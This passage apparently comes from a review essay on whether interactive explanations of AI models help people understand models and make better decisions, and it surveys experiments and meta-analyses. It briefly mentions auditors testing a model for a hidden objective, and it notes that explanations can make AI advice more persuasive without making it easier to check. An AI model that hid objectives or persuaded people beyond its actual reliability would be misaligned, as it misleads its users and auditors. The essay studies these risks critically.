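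A broader review, *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, is more favorable to interaction. It concludes that interactive explanations improve perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and AI, but take longer. Results are conflicting for both mental effort and overconfidence. This scoping review maps what studies have found without pooling the results into one average effect, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain if the people with fixed explanations had spent as long on them.

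### Did people have a question?

Controls may help mainly people who already have a question. A man whose chatbot keeps suggesting dresses has a reason to check which gender it has inferred, but someone looking at a photograph of a sparrow may not know which patches to try.

But the people who learned about the income model had no stake in it, and the researchers had written the questions for them. They still predicted the model's behavior better than the people who read a report, so an interface can apparently supply good questions. Having one's own question doesn't guarantee success either, since the auditing team that failed had the same question as the three that succeeded.

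Having a question may matter more for whether people look at an explanation at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. They took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. A disagreement gives people something to find out, so it might be better to offer controls at that point than to display them all the time.

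### New information or better pacing?

An interactive tool can give people information that the fixed version lacks, or it can present the same information in smaller pieces. The income experiment suggests that interaction can help without adding information, since both groups had the same explanations. In the bird experiment, every edit produced new information but people's judgments didn't noticeably improve, which suggests that new information alone isn't enough.

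Whether interaction helps probably depends on whether the new information answers the question people face. In the admissions experiment, participants who raised an applicant's grades saw how the algorithm treated grades, which is what the researchers then tested them on. A birdwatcher who selects different patches sees how the classifier's answer depends on those patches, but this is only indirect evidence about whether the bird is a summer tanager, which is what the birdwatcher needs to know.

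The same distinction helps explain why people valued the chatbot dashboard. They wanted to know what the model assumed about them, and a reading of its internals can show that fairly directly.

### Does the control have to be faithful?

People can't learn how a model works from a false account of it, as the experiment with inaccurate heatmaps showed.

However, faithfulness doesn't explain the differences in the table. The patches that people select in the bird classifier determine how it ranks the training images, but selecting them didn't measurably improve people's decisions. The chatbot controls were popular even though steering could have side effects.

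*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, arguing that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and highlights a route. Anyone can follow the route and see that it works, even if the AI found its answer in some other way. The argument doesn't extend to someone who wants to predict what the AI will do with the next maze, or to an auditor who needs to know why it acted as it did.

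### Understanding, decisions and changed models

The kind of outcome measured explains more of the difference between the cases than the other factors do. Interaction has helped most clearly when researchers tested what people knew about a model, as in the income and admissions experiments. It did not reliably improve people's decisions when they had to approve loans or identify birds. Lasting corrections did improve a classifier, but the person was supplying information to the model, so the gain doesn't show that the person learned anything.

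Research on AI assistance in general also gives reason for caution about decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure. The analysis did not separate interactive explanations from fixed ones, so it is evidence about explanations as a whole.

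A 2026 successor covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

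This time, explanations went with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The finding is exploratory, because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. It also doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose that people are right on a share h of cases, an AI is right on a share a, and people adopt the AI's answer on a randomly chosen share s. Their accuracy is then

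A = (1 − s)h + sa

If h is 60 percent and a is 80 percent, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 70 to 78 percent. An explanation could produce this gain just by making the AI more persuasive, and people would still do worse than the AI alone. The loan experiment gives some reason to suspect this. He and colleagues found that final decisions matched the AI's 74 percent of the time without explanations and 85 to 89 percent with them.

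People's existing knowledge may matter as much as any feature of the interface. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both. People were right about hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, and about birds 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

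Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the bird interface with selectable patches might be more useful to experienced birdwatchers than to the machine-learning students who tested it. Chatbot users are unusually well placed to judge what the AI infers about their age, gender and education, because they know these facts better than anyone else.

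### Making answers easier to check

Fok and Weld offer a simple theory of why explanations so rarely improve decisions, which is that they help only to the extent that people can use them to check the answer. In the ideal case, a person can always tell whether the AI is right and solves the remaining cases alone. If the AI is right on a share a and the person on a share h, their joint accuracy is

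a + (1 − a)h

Even an AI that was right only 10 percent of the time would then raise a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation made the answer easier to check. For a factual question, such an explanation might be a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a film review is much less useful, because a reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the review.

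The theory fits every case on the list, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were available. They also propose a better test, in which an AI says which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. Showing only the route to that exit shouldn't help people much, but showing the shortest route to each exit should, because they can then compare the three. Both versions are fixed displays, so the experiment would vary how easy the answer is to check without varying interaction.

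Most of the seven cases are compatible with the theory. A chatbot user can tell at a glance that the displayed gender is wrong. A birdwatcher can use a matching beak to check an answer only if they know what a cardinal's beak looks like. An auditor can use new prompts to test for a hidden objective, but only after thinking of what that objective might be.

An explanation can be interactive and still make checking easier. Two of the five successes involved interactive explanations, and Fok and Weld think some practical tasks may require explanations on request. They also warn that such explanations take more time and effort and can reinforce people's biases.

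### Does explaining a network require interaction?

The opposing view is that fixed explanations of image classifiers are inadequate however well they are designed. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Several kinds of heatmap highlighted the mouth, as most people would expect. But when the researchers darkened one person's skin and hair, an uncertain prediction became a confident "not smiling". Adding makeup to the same face produced a confident "smiling" without a noticeable change in expression.

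Kirchler and colleagues suspect that the makeup effect came from the training photographs of celebrities. Women at public events may be more likely than other celebrities to both wear makeup and smile. A heatmap shows where a network is sensitive, but not what would have to change there, and it is particularly bad at showing the effect of color. It can also confirm what people expected to see, so they may not investigate further.

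The tool lets users mix features from several photographs using an image generator and see how the classifier scores the result. Users change only the classifier's input, so the argument supports letting people experiment with a classifier, but not necessarily giving them access to its internals.

Software can make such changes automatically, but Kirchler and colleagues found that its "makeup" edit also altered the face's shape and expression. A person making the edit by hand can notice this and try again. The manual edits had side effects too, as the one that darkened the skin also enlarged the eyes somewhat. Makeup pushed the prediction the other way for another face, and darker skin made no difference to one very confident prediction. A user who stopped after one photograph could easily have inferred a rule that didn't hold for others.

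These examples make a good case against relying on heatmaps alone, but they come from the researchers' own exploration, not from an experiment with users. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that users of an interactive tool may still find what they expect, and recommend combining the tool with other methods.

The paper also shows why the title goes too far. Someone had to experiment with the classifier to discover the makeup effect, but the paper's readers learn about it from a few printed pictures. A developer looking for unknown faults probably also needs to experiment, but a person who only needs to know about a fault that others have found does not.

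### Better explanations without controls

A fixed explanation can't help people who don't read it. In Spillner and colleagues' study of university students, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed this instruction.

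That result exaggerates the problem somewhat. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Participants also took the task reasonably seriously. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent after it, close to the AI's own 73 percent. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people hesitated over harder cases.

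Written explanations held people's attention longest and made those who had disagreed with the AI much more likely to adopt its answer. But participants with no experience of AI adopted the answer 73 percent of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right (77 percent). These comparisons are exploratory and some groups are small, but they suggest that the text persuaded people without helping them check the answer, so getting people to read more may not solve the problem.

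Adding controls might hold people's attention, but people can ignore controls as well, as many did in the sparrow experiment.

Another approach keeps explanations static but trains a model to write ones that lead people to better decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for judging whether a person or an AI had written a short post. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw each post with hints from several leading language models about what to look for. The volunteers were right only 51.3 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

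The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator, a small network that predicts how people will respond to a given post and set of hints. They then trained another language model to write hints that the simulator predicted would work. If q is the predicted probability that a person answers correctly, the main part of the reward was

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

Hints that give people a 90 percent chance of being right earn about 0.9, hints that leave that chance at 50 percent earn 0.3, and hints that lower it to 10 percent earn −1.3. The model therefore loses more for misleading people badly than it gains for helping them.

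In a new experiment with 693 people, estimated accuracy was 63.7 percent with these hints. It was 55.1 percent when the researchers trained the simulator on an AI's decisions instead of people's, and 51.0 percent when they trained the hint writer on an AI's preferences. Everyone saw a fixed set of hints, so the 8.6-point gain over the better alternative came entirely from the hints' content. This gain is larger than most of the studies of interactive explanations have found for decisions.

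This experiment by Shu and colleagues had no group without hints and no group with interactive hints, so it can't show how much the hints helped overall or whether interactive controls would have added anything. The hints' wording could also imply an answer, though they weren't allowed to state one. For the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous", a hint about neatly balanced emotions suggests an AI author, while one about informal language suggests a person.

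Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people picking up the model's answer, without becoming better at judging the text. The untrained version of the same language model was right 76.4 percent of the time when it took a participant's place in the earlier stage, so just showing people its answer might have worked better. The hints also describe the post, not how the model works, so people could benefit from them without understanding the model.

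### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also benefit from a network's internals without operating any controls themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself and became far stronger than any person. A journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

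The researchers used an optimization method to find directions in AlphaZero's activations that represent concepts. Roughly, they looked for a direction **v** that gives a higher score to the activations **z**₊ along AlphaZero's preferred line of play than to the activations **z**₋ along a weaker one:

**v** · **z**₊ ≥ **v** · **z**₋

The researchers required this to hold across many positions, and they preferred directions that used few of the activation's numbers. They then discarded concepts that seemed familiar from human games and concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples.

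Four chess grandmasters took part in the study. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first set, though by differing amounts. The researchers and their software had worked with the model's internals, while the grandmasters learned from examples, without labels to interpret or activations to edit.

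This result is encouraging because the test required people to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar positions. But the study had no control group, and four people are too few to estimate a typical gain. The grandmasters might have improved because they had warmed up or got used to this style of puzzle. They might also have learned just as much from any set of strong moves by AlphaZero. A useful control group would study AlphaZero's solutions to positions that researchers had chosen without looking at its activations, then take the same final test.
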